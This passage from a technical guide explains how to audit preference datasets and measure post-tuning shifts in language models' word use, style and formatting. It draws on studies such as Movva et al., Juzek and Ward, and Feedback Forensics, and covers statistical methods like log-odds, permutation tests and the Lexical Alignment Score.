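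Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values more strongly than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, only about five passed. These steps find the measurable preferences without using labels, so a developer can run them before paying raters.

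Finally, a logistic regression for each feature estimates how it relates to the raters' choices:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the sum into a probability, z is the feature's value for the pair, and ℓ is the word count of answer A minus that of answer B. α is a constant, and γ captures the effect of length. β shows whether answers with more of the trait tend to win at a given difference in length. Without the length term, traits that merely accompany long answers could look like preferences. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in predicted win rate, which is easier to interpret.

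They tested how much the features explain by using them to predict the raters' choices, and measured accuracy by AUC. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which answer A won than to a randomly chosen pair in which A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

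The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor's list of features would therefore leave out most of what a reward model could learn from HH-RLHF. This may be partly because the method ignores the prompt. In a related test that used full embeddings instead of features, adding terms that combined the prompt with the answer raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

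Some Community Alignment raters explained why they preferred an answer, which provides another check. In 60% of 5,000 cases, a language model matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Correctness may largely determine the labels on these prompts, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The LMArena findings therefore provide little evidence about many of the programming prompts, even though programming is LMArena's largest subject.

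They also claim only that a feature correlates with raters' choices, not that it causes them. A rater may have chosen an answer for another quality that tends to accompany the feature. But they point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the choice, just as "crucial" became more common in the earlier example although no rater cared about the word.

### Same instructions, different preferences

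PRISM and Community Alignment gave their raters the same instructions but measured different preferences. PRISM's answers came from many models, while Community Alignment's came from only one. The table shows some of the features Movva and colleagues found in each dataset, with the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Trait of an answer | Dataset | Pairs that differ on it | Change in win rate |
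|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | PRISM | 23% | +44 |
| Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | 20% | −14 |
| Avoids the phrase "As an AI" | PRISM | 11% | +5 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | Community Alignment | 27% | −25 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Community Alignment | 13% | −34 |
| Focus on luxury | Community Alignment | 10% | −10 |

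PRISM yielded no feature for luxury, and Community Alignment yielded none for refusals. A developer would therefore learn little from PRISM about whether travellers want expensive hotels, and little from Community Alignment about when a model should decline to answer. Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how the answers were generated. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the datasets also differed in their raters and prompts. A cleaner test would be to generate answers to the same prompts with both methods and compare the resulting features, which would require no new labels.

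Some features closely match particular phrases or subjects. In HH-RLHF, answers that ended with a generic question such as "Anything else?" had a predicted win rate 8 points higher, as did answers that mentioned children. But 32 features based on the meaning of whole answers would probably miss a slight preference for a single word, so an auditor should also compare how often each word appears in the preferred and rejected answers.

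The same trait can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets on the same 12 traits. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms did better on Reddit but worse in Community Alignment. An informal tone helped strongly on LMArena but hurt more than any other trait in PRISM.

The datasets conflict more seriously over refusals. On LMArena, a refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred the answer that complied with a toxic request. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who combined the datasets would therefore train on conflicting labels. Relabelling the LMArena pairs can change what a reward model learns about safety.

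### Preferences that vary by topic

Preferences can also differ between topics within one dataset. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 older comparisons from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They showed GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and the winner, and asked it for the likely reasons for the choice. They merged its 4,469 distinct reasons into 21 common categories.

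Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. In computer science and AI, humour and engagement were almost absent. In the arts and humanities, humour, creativity and diverse viewpoints were more common than elsewhere, while clarity, accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness were less common than average.

These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, and the model may have cited humour for a poem because humour is a plausible reason to like one. When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to judge why the original users had chosen the winners, the participants selected GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time. This makes the guesses more credible, although the participants were also guessing. The answers may also have differed less in humour on some topics than on others. If neither answer to a coding question contains a joke, humour can't explain the choice, even if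 the user would have enjoyed one.

Jung and colleagues found that model rankings also vary by topic. The ranking for home maintenance correlated with the overall ranking at more than 0.93, but the ranking for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers used a language model to generate explanations for these wins, which were mostly about correct and precise handling of structured data. Differences in ranking may therefore reflect what models do well in each topic as much as what users like.

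Maths questions make it easier to separate correctness from style. Jung and colleagues selected 2,143 comparisons with a definite answer, in which two language models gave the same verdict on whether each response was correct. When only one response was correct, users chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, users still picked a winner in 56% of cases. Half of the winning answers were concise and nearly half went beyond the minimum explanation, which doesn't suggest a simple preference for short or long answers.

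A single topic can have too few comparisons to reveal a preference. On political questions, Jung and colleagues found 81 comparisons with a winner in which one answer took a side and the other presented several viewpoints. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%), so the data don't show a preference either way. A strong overall preference for neutral answers could come entirely from other topics. An auditor should therefore repeat the regression within each large topic and report the margin of error for small ones.

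### Gaps and what they predict

The table summarizes three gaps an auditor can find before training. Vodrahalli and colleagues provide direct evidence for the effect of one-sided labels. They used DPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, only on pairs in which conciseness appeared to explain the choice, and the models' answers became 60% shorter. The other predictions follow from how preference tuning works, and an auditor should test them on the trained model.

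| Gap | How to find it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prompts | Compare the inventory with a list of expected uses | Habits learned on other prompts may carry over, with no labels or KL penalty on these prompts to limit them |
| Identical answers | Check whether paired answers on the topic differ in the trait | The labels don't teach the model whether to use the trait, but its frequency may change along with related traits |
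| One-sided labels | Look for traits that nearly always win or lose after controlling for length | The trait becomes more or less common, perhaps even where raters would want the opposite |

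## Measuring changes in word use

An auditor can use an inventory of the training data to make predictions about the tuned model, then test them by comparing texts the model wrote before and after tuning. Counting the words is easy, but it is harder to collect two sets of texts that differ only because of the tuning, and to distinguish a change in the model's word use from a chance difference in subject matter.

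### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, an auditor compares the SFT checkpoint with the one saved right after preference tuning. Many developers release only the base model and the finished chat model (often called the instruct model). As a result, much of the published evidence on vocabulary reflects all of post-training.

Both checkpoints should get the same prompts, because otherwise a difference in subject can be mistaken for a difference in vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward chose a task that base and instruct models can both do. They cut scientific abstracts in half and told both models to continue the article. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) gave the base model only the half-abstract, while the instruct model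 also got a system message telling it to reply with only the continuation.

Identical prompts remove one difference between the models, but an instruction is an odd thing for a base model to continue. Separate prompts suit each model better, but their wording can affect the result. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, measured how much a system prompt matters for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Changing only the random seed produced a ranking of overused words that correlated at about 0.99 with the original. Removing the system prompt lowered the correlation to 0.90 in English and Spanish and 0.83 in Czech. An auditor should therefore try at least two prompt wordings and put more trust in words whose use rises under all of them.

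Continuing an abstract is also unlike chatting, so the test may miss words that the tuned model favours in jokes or travel advice. To test ordinary questions, an auditor can put a few sample questions and answers before the real question so that the base model continues the pattern, but the model may also copy the samples' style. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with a preference-tuned one avoids this problem because both can answer questions without samples.

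Instruct models are also trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separates the system message, the user's message and the reply. Without it, an instruct model may behave more like a base model, and the auditor may miss the habits they are looking for. The auditor should prompt tuned checkpoints with the template used in their training and the base model with plain text.

### Temperature, length and the human baseline

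At temperature 0, a model always writes its most likely next token. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it can hide a word that the model would choose one time in five. Chat products usually sample with some randomness, so such words can appear in them. In Juzek's test, temperature made little difference to the words GPT-4.1-mini used most. The ranking of its 200 most-used words at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correlated at 0.976 or better with the ranking at 0. Juzek didn't report the same check for rare words.

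Sampler settings, such as a rule that discards unlikely tokens, also limit which words can appear. *Lost in Sampling* (2026) measures reachability, or how many words a model can still produce under such settings. When each base model and its instruct version used the same settings, reachability averaged 0.740 for base models and 0.728 for instruct models, though for Gemma-3-12B the instruct version scored higher. An auditor who used different settings for the two versions could easily mistake a sampler effect for a tuning effect of that size.

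Length matters because openings and endings have their own vocabulary. A model that stops early or hits a length limit will write fewer concluding phrases. Juzek and Ward cut off continuations at twice the length of the input. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez blocked the end-of-text token until a continuation reached 120 tokens and stopped it at 200. They also banned repeats of any four-token sequence, since models at temperature 0 can get stuck repeating themselves. These controls make the texts easier to compare, but a model prevented from stopping writes text it would otherwise have left out.

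A human baseline is also useful, because the base model isn't a neutral standard of good English. When abstracts are split, this baseline is the real second half of each abstract. Both studies used abstracts published before ChatGPT, because later ones may contain chatbot prose. Juzek and colleagues point out two remaining problems. The human text always comes from the end of an abstract, where a word like "firstly" may be rare for reasons unrelated to models. The abstracts were also very likely in the models' pretraining data, which could make the base models' output look especially human.

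### Cleaning the texts without changing the words

Raw continuations contain loops, greetings and remarks to the user. Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to remove them, asking it to return only the cleaned abstract. However, GPT-4o could add words that it tends to overuse. If it added "nuanced" to just ten of the Instruct model's continuations, the word's rate would rise by about 4.5 per million.

Juzek and colleagues used stricter rules. They told GPT-4.1-mini to delete text but never to paraphrase or reorder it, and to keep any doubtful passages. They cleaned human and model texts in the same way and recorded the changes. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used similar rules with GPT-4o-mini but acknowledge that the cleaner could still introduce subtle artefacts.

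An auditor can check for insertions automatically, because if the cleaner only deleted text, every word of the cleaned version appears in the original in the same order. But deletion can also bias the counts. A rule that removes "Certainly, here is..." removes a phrase that the tuned model really does tend to produce, and a rule against addressing the reader may remove whole sentences. It is best to publish counts from before and after cleaning, or to use a fixed script, as Juzek did for the 34 languages.

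### How much text is enough

Rare words need large samples. For two models that each write n words, a standard approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the word's true rates in the two models. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84. Distinguishing 5 occurrences per million from 10 then requires 7.85 × 600,000, or about 4.7 million words per model, which is roughly 20,000 answers of 230 words each. With 2.2 million words per model, the chance of detecting that difference is about 50%.

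The formula assumes that occurrences are independent. If every answer that contains the word uses it exactly twice, the auditor needs 9.4 million words, because the second use in an answer adds no information.

Testing many words requires an even larger sample. Even if tuning had changed nothing, 10,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to about 4.6 and the required sample to 17.5 million words per model. An auditor can avoid much of this increase by naming a few suspect words in advance, perhaps from the preference data, or by finding candidates in one half of the texts and testing only those in the other half.

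Large changes take much less text to detect. By the same formula, fewer than 200,000 words per model are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.6 per million words from one of 51.4, the difference Juzek and Ward found for "nuanced".

### Llama before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward compared Llama 3.2-3B Base with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, small models from Meta with about three billion parameters. They sampled 10,000 abstracts published in 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and dropped those with fewer than 40 words, which left 9,853. After cleaning, the models' continuations of these abstracts came to 2.3 million words for Base and 2.2 million for Instruct. A program labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together.

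They calculated each word's rate per million and its percentage increase from Base to Instruct. The table lists five of the words with the largest increases. The counts are approximate, reconstructed from the rates and the corpus sizes, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Approximate counts | Increase | Smoothed log-odds | z |
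|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 1 and 113 | +8343% | 4.37 | 5.3 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 10 and 275 | +2829% | 3.31 | 10.5 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 1 and 36 | +2591% | 3.24 | 3.9 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1 and 24 | +1663% | 2.84 | 3.4 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 14 and 227 | +1598% | 2.80 | 10.3 |

A rate of 0.6 per million in 2.3 million words is about 1.4 occurrences, so Base wrote "nuanced" once or twice. If the +8343% figure is based on one occurrence, a second would have cut it to about +4100%, and with none the percentage would be undefined. The rise itself is more certain, because even if Base's true rate were 3 per million, Instruct would still use "nuanced" 17 times as often.

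Ranking words by percentage increase favours words that Base hardly used. Fourteen of the 19 words in Juzek and Ward's printed table have the same Base rate of 0.6. Some of them, such as "necessitate", look like stylistic choices, but others seem to be there only because of what the sampled abstracts happened to discuss. Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts in their sample discussed radar, and that Instruct kept using the word in its continuations while Base didn't. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, probably has a similar explanation, since one or two abstracts about it could account for all 24 occurrences.

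A percentage can also make a large change look small. Juzek and Ward report that "of" rose by 2%. If "of" makes up 3% of the text, that increase adds 600 occurrences per million words, about twelve times as many as "nuanced" gained.

The labelling software also introduced errors. The list has the adjective "nuanced" at 51.4 per million and the verb "nuance" at 39. Most uses of the verb are probably the adjective with the wrong label, so the true rate for "nuanced" is probably closer to 90. An auditor should read a sample of sentences for every word near the top of a list.

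Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base. Instruct also used 813 of these words significantly more often than people did in the original second halves of the abstracts. Post-training therefore seems to have moved the model's use of these words away from human usage rather than corrected a shortage in the base model. But both comparisons used the same Instruct texts, so a word that was common in those texts by chance could appear overused in both. Repeating the comparisons with new continuations of different abstracts would be a stronger check.

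The study covers one model family and one kind of writing. The researchers consider preference tuning the most likely cause of the increases, and they later tested whether raters prefer such words. But word counts alone can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the rest of post-training.

### Words that cluster in a few texts

Juzek and Ward used a chi-square test to decide which differences were significant. The test compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both models used the word at the same rate:

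X² = (|O₁ − E₁| − ½)²/E₁ + (|O₂ − E₂| − ½)²/E₂

For "theanine", the observed counts are about 1 and 24, and the expected counts are about 12.8 and 12.2. X² is about 20, and the p-value is below 0.00001. But the test assumes that each word in the corpus is drawn independently, whereas a text that mentions theanine once is likely to mention it again.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares how often male and female authors used the name "Matilda" in British fiction. Men used it 56.7 times per million words and women 20.2 times, but all 408 uses by men came from a single text. The chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.0001, while a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples whole texts, gave 0.78. The log-likelihood ratio test, a common alternative to chi-square, also ignores how a word's uses are spread across texts. Lijffijt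 and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, Welch's t-test or the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, with each text as one observation, and note that chi-square is also unsuitable when counts fall below five.

An auditor can also use a permutation test. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) shows that these tests work with almost any measure of how strongly a word distinguishes two collections, including a ratio. When two models have answered the same prompts, the auditor can randomly decide for each prompt whether to swap the two answers, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. If every use of "theanine" came from the two continuations of one abstract, every shuffle would give a difference of the same size, in one direction or the other, and the p-value would be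 1.

Reporting document prevalence, the share of texts that contain the word at least once, also exposes clustering. It would show whether Instruct used "radar" in thirty continuations or in three. But document prevalence depends on text length. A randomly scattered word that makes up one in every thousand words appears in about 10% of 100-word answers and 26% of 300-word answers. Since preference tuning often makes answers longer, it can raise the document prevalence of almost every word without changing any word's rate per million.

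### Smoothed log-odds

The log-odds ratio compares the odds of a word in the two sets of texts, and smoothing keeps it finite when one count is zero. If Instruct uses a word a times in N_I words and Base uses it b times in N_B words, a simple version is

δ = log[(a + ½)/(N_I − a + ½)] − log[(b + ½)/(N_B − b + ½)]

The score z is δ divided by its approximate standard error, √(1/(a + ½) + 1/(b + ½)), and so accounts for the amount of evidence. In the Llama table, "theanine" has a larger percentage increase than "secondly", but its z is a third as large because Base used "theanine" only once.

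Adding more than a half to each count pulls estimates based on few occurrences closer to zero, an effect called shrinkage. With ten added to each count, the log-odds for "theanine" fall from 2.84 to 1.17, while those for "secondly" fall only from 2.80 to 2.33. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) recommends shrinkage for finding the words that distinguish political parties, because it avoids infinite estimates and reduces the influence of quirks in the sample. A common refinement adds a different amount for each word, based on its frequency in a background collection of texts.

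The auditor chooses the amount of smoothing and should report it, because it can change how the rare words rank. Smoothing doesn't correct for clustering. The formula treats all 36 occurrences of "radar" as independent, which gives a z of 3.9, normally strong evidence. It is safer to rank words by log-odds and to test significance by resampling whole texts.

### The Lexical Alignment Score

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez designed the Lexical Alignment Score to compare a model's vocabulary with human usage without anyone picking words by hand. They tested base and instruct versions of six model families (Falcon-3, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Yi-1.5), with four to eight billion parameters, on 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021.

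The score uses document prevalence but removes the effect of length. From each continuation, the researchers took a window of 50 tokens, grouping the forms of each word as before, and recorded only whether a word appeared in it. The window's relative position was the same in the human, base and instruct texts for a given abstract. If any of the three was too short, they dropped the abstract. The smoothed prevalence of word w is

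ℓ(w) = (c(w) + ½)/(R + 1)

where c(w) is the number of windows that contain the word and R is the number of abstracts. The score for a word is the model's prevalence minus the human prevalence:

wLAS(w) = ℓ_model(w) − ℓ_human(w)

A word that appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human windows scores 0.08. A negative score means the model underuses the word. Ming and colleagues measured prevalence in a similar way and averaged over four windows per text to get a more stable estimate.

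Across the instruct models, "these" (0.162), "to" (0.123) and "suggest" (0.093) had the highest scores. "Furthermore" scored 0.077 and "crucial" 0.053. The score for "suggest" was slightly higher across the base models (0.096), so the overuse existed before post-training, which is why the comparison should include the base model. The researchers' second measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, corrects for overuse already present in the base model.

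Common words fill the top of the list partly because the score is a difference between proportions. Monroe and colleagues saw the same thing in US Senate speeches on abortion, where "to" came out as a leading Democratic word and "the" as a Republican one. They attribute this to random variation, which is largest for frequent words, but advise against simply deleting such words, since that would have removed "her" from the abortion speeches. Random variation can't explain the result for "to" here, because with roughly 40,000 windows per model, the standard error of a difference is at most about 0.004. The models do use "to" more often in these texts, although a reader may not notice.

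However, the score stays close to zero for rare words, even those a reader might notice. At 51.4 per million, "nuanced" would appear in about 0.26% of 50-word windows. Even if human authors almost never used it, its score would be below 0.003. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using ratios to find such words.

To score a whole text or collection, they square the score of every token's word, average the squares, and take the square root:

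uLAS = √[ (1/T) · Σ wLAS(w_t)² ]

Here T is the number of tokens and w_t is the word at position t. In the researchers' example, "Our work shows how" scores 0.014 and "Our work highlights how" scores 0.019. Squaring stops overused and underused words from cancelling each other out and gives large differences more weight.

Post-training lowered the overall score in five of the six families, which means their word use moved closer to human usage. Counting only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reversed this result in four families and weakened it in the rest.

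The overall score is hard to interpret on its own. On 8,400 further abstracts, Falcon's score fell from 0.0346 to 0.0306 after post-training, but the human texts scored 0.0304. Each use of a word such as "these" adds the same amount to the score whether a human or a model wrote it. The scores for individual words are more useful to an auditor looking for a specific habit.

Changing the window size or the random seed had little effect, and the method recovered 240 of the 291 words on an earlier published list of AI-associated vocabulary. But Juzek wrote or co-wrote this study, the earlier Llama comparison and the 34-language study, and the first two used PubMed abstracts. A replication by another group on other kinds of text would be stronger evidence than the agreement among these studies.

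### Counting words in groups

Counting related words together makes rare patterns of word use easier to detect, because the counts add up. Ming and colleagues grouped words by origin and found that most instruct models used a larger share of words from French or Latin, such as "enhance", than their base models did. They suggest this is a shift towards more prestigious language but say this needs more evidence.

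Llama was an exception. The share of French and Latin words rose among its nouns and among its adverbs but fell overall. This happened because post-training also made nouns and adverbs a smaller part of the text, which outweighed the increases within each class. An auditor who counts words in groups should therefore check each group as well as the total.

### The same habits in 34 languages

Juzek's 34-language study used news instead of scientific writing. For each language, he took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the real second half. He recorded whether each word appeared in a window of 12 tokens and ranked words by the log prevalence ratio:

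LPR(w) = log[ ℓ_model(w) / ℓ_human(w) ]

This measure highlights the rare words that the Lexical Alignment Score misses. To limit noise, Juzek excluded words that the model used in fewer than 20 windows. In English, "additionally" ranked first, appearing in 421 windows from the model and none from the human texts. "Emphasize" ranked second, with 5,180 windows from the model and 16 from the human texts. By absolute difference, "emphasize" would rank far ahead of "additionally", since it appeared in about 5% of the model's windows.

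The human count of zero for "additionally" may exaggerate the difference, because the word usually opens a sentence. Each human continuation here is the second half of a sentence, while the model could finish that sentence and start another.

Words with similar meanings were overused in many of the languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns such as "importance" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. Juzek judged these matches by hand, using translation software and informal checks by proficient speakers. In a numerical comparison of word meanings, the overused words were also more similar across languages than chance would explain.

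One possible explanation is that preferences learned mainly from English feedback spill over to words with similar meanings in other languages. Juzek also points to the large share of English in pretraining data. He can't distinguish between these explanations because OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4.1-mini for comparison.

Juzek then looked for the same words in published news. For each language, he compared how often the 20 most overused words appeared in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of a matched set of ordinary words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with changes ranging from +88.9% in Romanian to −33.2% in Persian. All 34 changes, including the decreases, were significant in a chi-square test. With billions of words, however, almost any difference is significant,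 including one caused by a change in which news sites the collection covers. These results don't prove that chatbots caused the rise, but they are a good reason to take a human baseline from before ChatGPT.

Lists of overused words don't transfer reliably between models. Juzek's English ranking for GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, but at only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of research papers, found that every model it tested except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore". The word's frequency in abstracts had risen sharply and then fallen back close to its earlier trend. An auditor who searches only for "delve" and "furthermore" could therefore clear a model that overuses other words, and should count every word for each new model.

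## Measuring changes in style and format

Two answers can use nearly the same words but read very differently if one is a single paragraph and the other has three headings, a bulleted list and a cheerful offer of more help. Word counts miss most of these differences, so an auditor also needs to measure style and format on the same prompts and checkpoints.

### What to measure

A script can count some features directly, while others need a grammar tagger or a language model acting as a judge. Formatting is easy for a script to find because chat models usually write it in Markdown, which puts asterisks around bold words and hash signs before headings.

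| Feature | Measure | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median words per answer | A token limit cuts off the longest answers |
| Headings, lists, bold type | Markdown marks per answer and per 1,000 words | Longer answers have more of everything |
| Emoji | Share of answers with at least one | Too few cases to detect a change |
| Stock openings and endings | Share of answers that match a list of phrases | The list misses paraphrases and new phrases |
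| Sentence patterns | Rates of grammatical features, repeated part-of-speech sequences | Tagging mistakes, differences in subject or genre |
| Hedging | Words such as "may" and "perhaps" per 1,000 words | These words have other uses, and some caution is justified |
| Tone | A model judge that answers a fixed question about two answers | The judge may read the question in its own way |

Part-of-speech sequences reveal patterns that repeat even when the words change. "A vibrant city with a rich history" and "a quiet town with a long memory" have no nouns or adjectives in common, but a tagger gives both the same seven labels in the same order. Repeated phrases are easier to count. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports raw counts, not rates, for the phrase "one of the most", which appears 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in a human one.

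Even simple counts can be inaccurate. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) searched for contractions such as "don't" in texts from 12 models and found eight characters used as apostrophes. A search for the standard apostrophe alone would have missed some contractions, and might have missed more from one model than from another.

### Why length has to be controlled

Suppose the typical answer to a set of prompts has 200 words before tuning and 400 words after it.

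| Feature | Per answer, before | Per answer, after | Per 1,000 words, before | Per 1,000 words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bold phrases | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Closing offers of help | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

The number of lists per answer doubled only because the answers became twice as long, and the share of answers containing a list would rise for the same reason. Bold type, however, became more frequent per word. Every answer still has a closing offer, but the rate of these offers per word fell by half because the answers were longer. An auditor should therefore count openings and endings per answer.

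Length also distorts the type-token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary variety that divides the number of different words in a text by its total words. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. Rudnicka and Juzek found that GPT-3.5, which wrote short texts, had one of the highest ratios, and they attribute the ranking largely to length. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of scientific papers averaged 155 words and had a ratio of 0.73. Reviews from 12 models averaged between 194 and 516 words, with ratios from 0.57 to 0.70. Length probably explains part of that gap but not all of it, since Llama-3.3-70B wrote the shortest reviews of the 12 models and also had the lowest ratio.

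*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) does control for length when comparing human comments on essays with comments from a model trained on human comments with SFT. The model used a smaller variety of words and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Questions appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments in its training data. SFT can therefore exaggerate a pattern in the training data even without preference tuning.

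If tuning makes answers longer mostly by adding lists, comparing only answers of equal length hides a change that users will see. An auditor should therefore report both the change per answer, which users experience, and the change at a given length, which helps explain it.

### Grammar before and after tuning

Linguists have long compared kinds of writing by counting grammatical features, and Douglas Biber's list of features is a standard choice. Reinhart and colleagues used 66 of them in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, the first 500 words of human texts and asked for the next 500. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "highlighting the need for reform", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations,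 nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "improvement", 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier that had to identify whether a text came from a human or one of the six models, and which model, was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift in essays. Essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. When people revised essays without a model, the rate of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%, so ordinary editing doesn't explain shifts of this size.

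These figures compare tuned models with people, and some of the difference may already exist in the base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far a model's style is from human writing. It places human and model texts on Biber's broader dimensions of style and divides the average difference between them by the standard error of the difference between two consecutive chunks of human text. The division accounts for how much a person's style varies from one page to the next. An auditor who applied this measure to the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model could see at which stage the style moved away from human writing.

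Tuning may increase or reduce a model's use of formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words, and the instruct model used 5 in 9,241. In Lambert's examples, by contrast, preference tuning added headers and lists. The prompts may explain the difference, since lists suit essays less than they suit answers to factual questions.

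In the same experiment, the base model's text contained four em dashes and the instruct model's contained none. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about one time in twenty. An OpenAI model used 14 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the paper concludes that Meta's RLHF suppressed em dash use while OpenAI's amplified it. The evidence for this is weak because the Llama comparison covers all of post-training, not just RLHF, and there is no figure for OpenAI's base model to show how much tuning raised the rate.

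### Scoring tone with a model judge

A script can't count traits such as friendliness, so *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that uses a language model to judge them. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the model picks the one that shows a trait more, such as the one that "has a friendlier tone", or reports that the trait doesn't separate them. The standard list has 40 traits, and the main experiments used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge.

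The toolkit then compares the judge's choices with the raters' choices. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Agreement is how often the raters preferred the answer with more of the trait, leaving out ties. Together they give a score called strength:

strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Suppose one answer has more bold type in 60 of 100 pairs, and raters prefer that answer in 34 of the 60. Relevance is 0.60, agreement is 0.567, and strength is 0.08. A strength of zero can mean that raters are indifferent to the trait or that the answers rarely differ in it, so an auditor should look at relevance and agreement separately.

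An auditor can use the same method to compare two versions of a model by replacing the raters' choice with a label for the version that wrote each answer. Findeis and colleagues compared the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena with the publicly released version. The LMArena version had strength scores of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics and 0.95 for enthusiasm, where 1 would mean it showed more of the trait in every pair. Unlike the regression that Movva and colleagues used, strength does not control for length, so some of the other differences may simply accompany longer answers.

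To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons on ten traits. The judge agreed with the combined human labels 80% of the time on whether a trait separated the answers. When it did according to both, the judge's choice of answer matched the human choice 88% of the time on average. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often (82% and 88%), so the judge was roughly as reliable as another person. The judge did worst on factual correctness, where it matched the human choice only 64% of the time.

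Measured differences in style between two models can depend on which language model is the judge. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 for casual language when Gemini-2.5-Flash was the judge and 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming any difference between model families with a judge from another family. Bold type doesn't need a judge, because a script can count the marks.

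### Bold type on LMArena and in PRISM

Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to 10,000 English conversations from LMArena and about 8,000 from PRISM, whose prompts focus on controversial and value-laden subjects. The table shows two of their results, converted into win rates for the answer with more of the trait.

| Trait | Dataset | Pairs that differ on it | Win rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
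| Bold and italics | LMArena | 60% | 56.5% | 0.08 |
| Bold and italics | PRISM | 2% | 67.5% | 0.01 |
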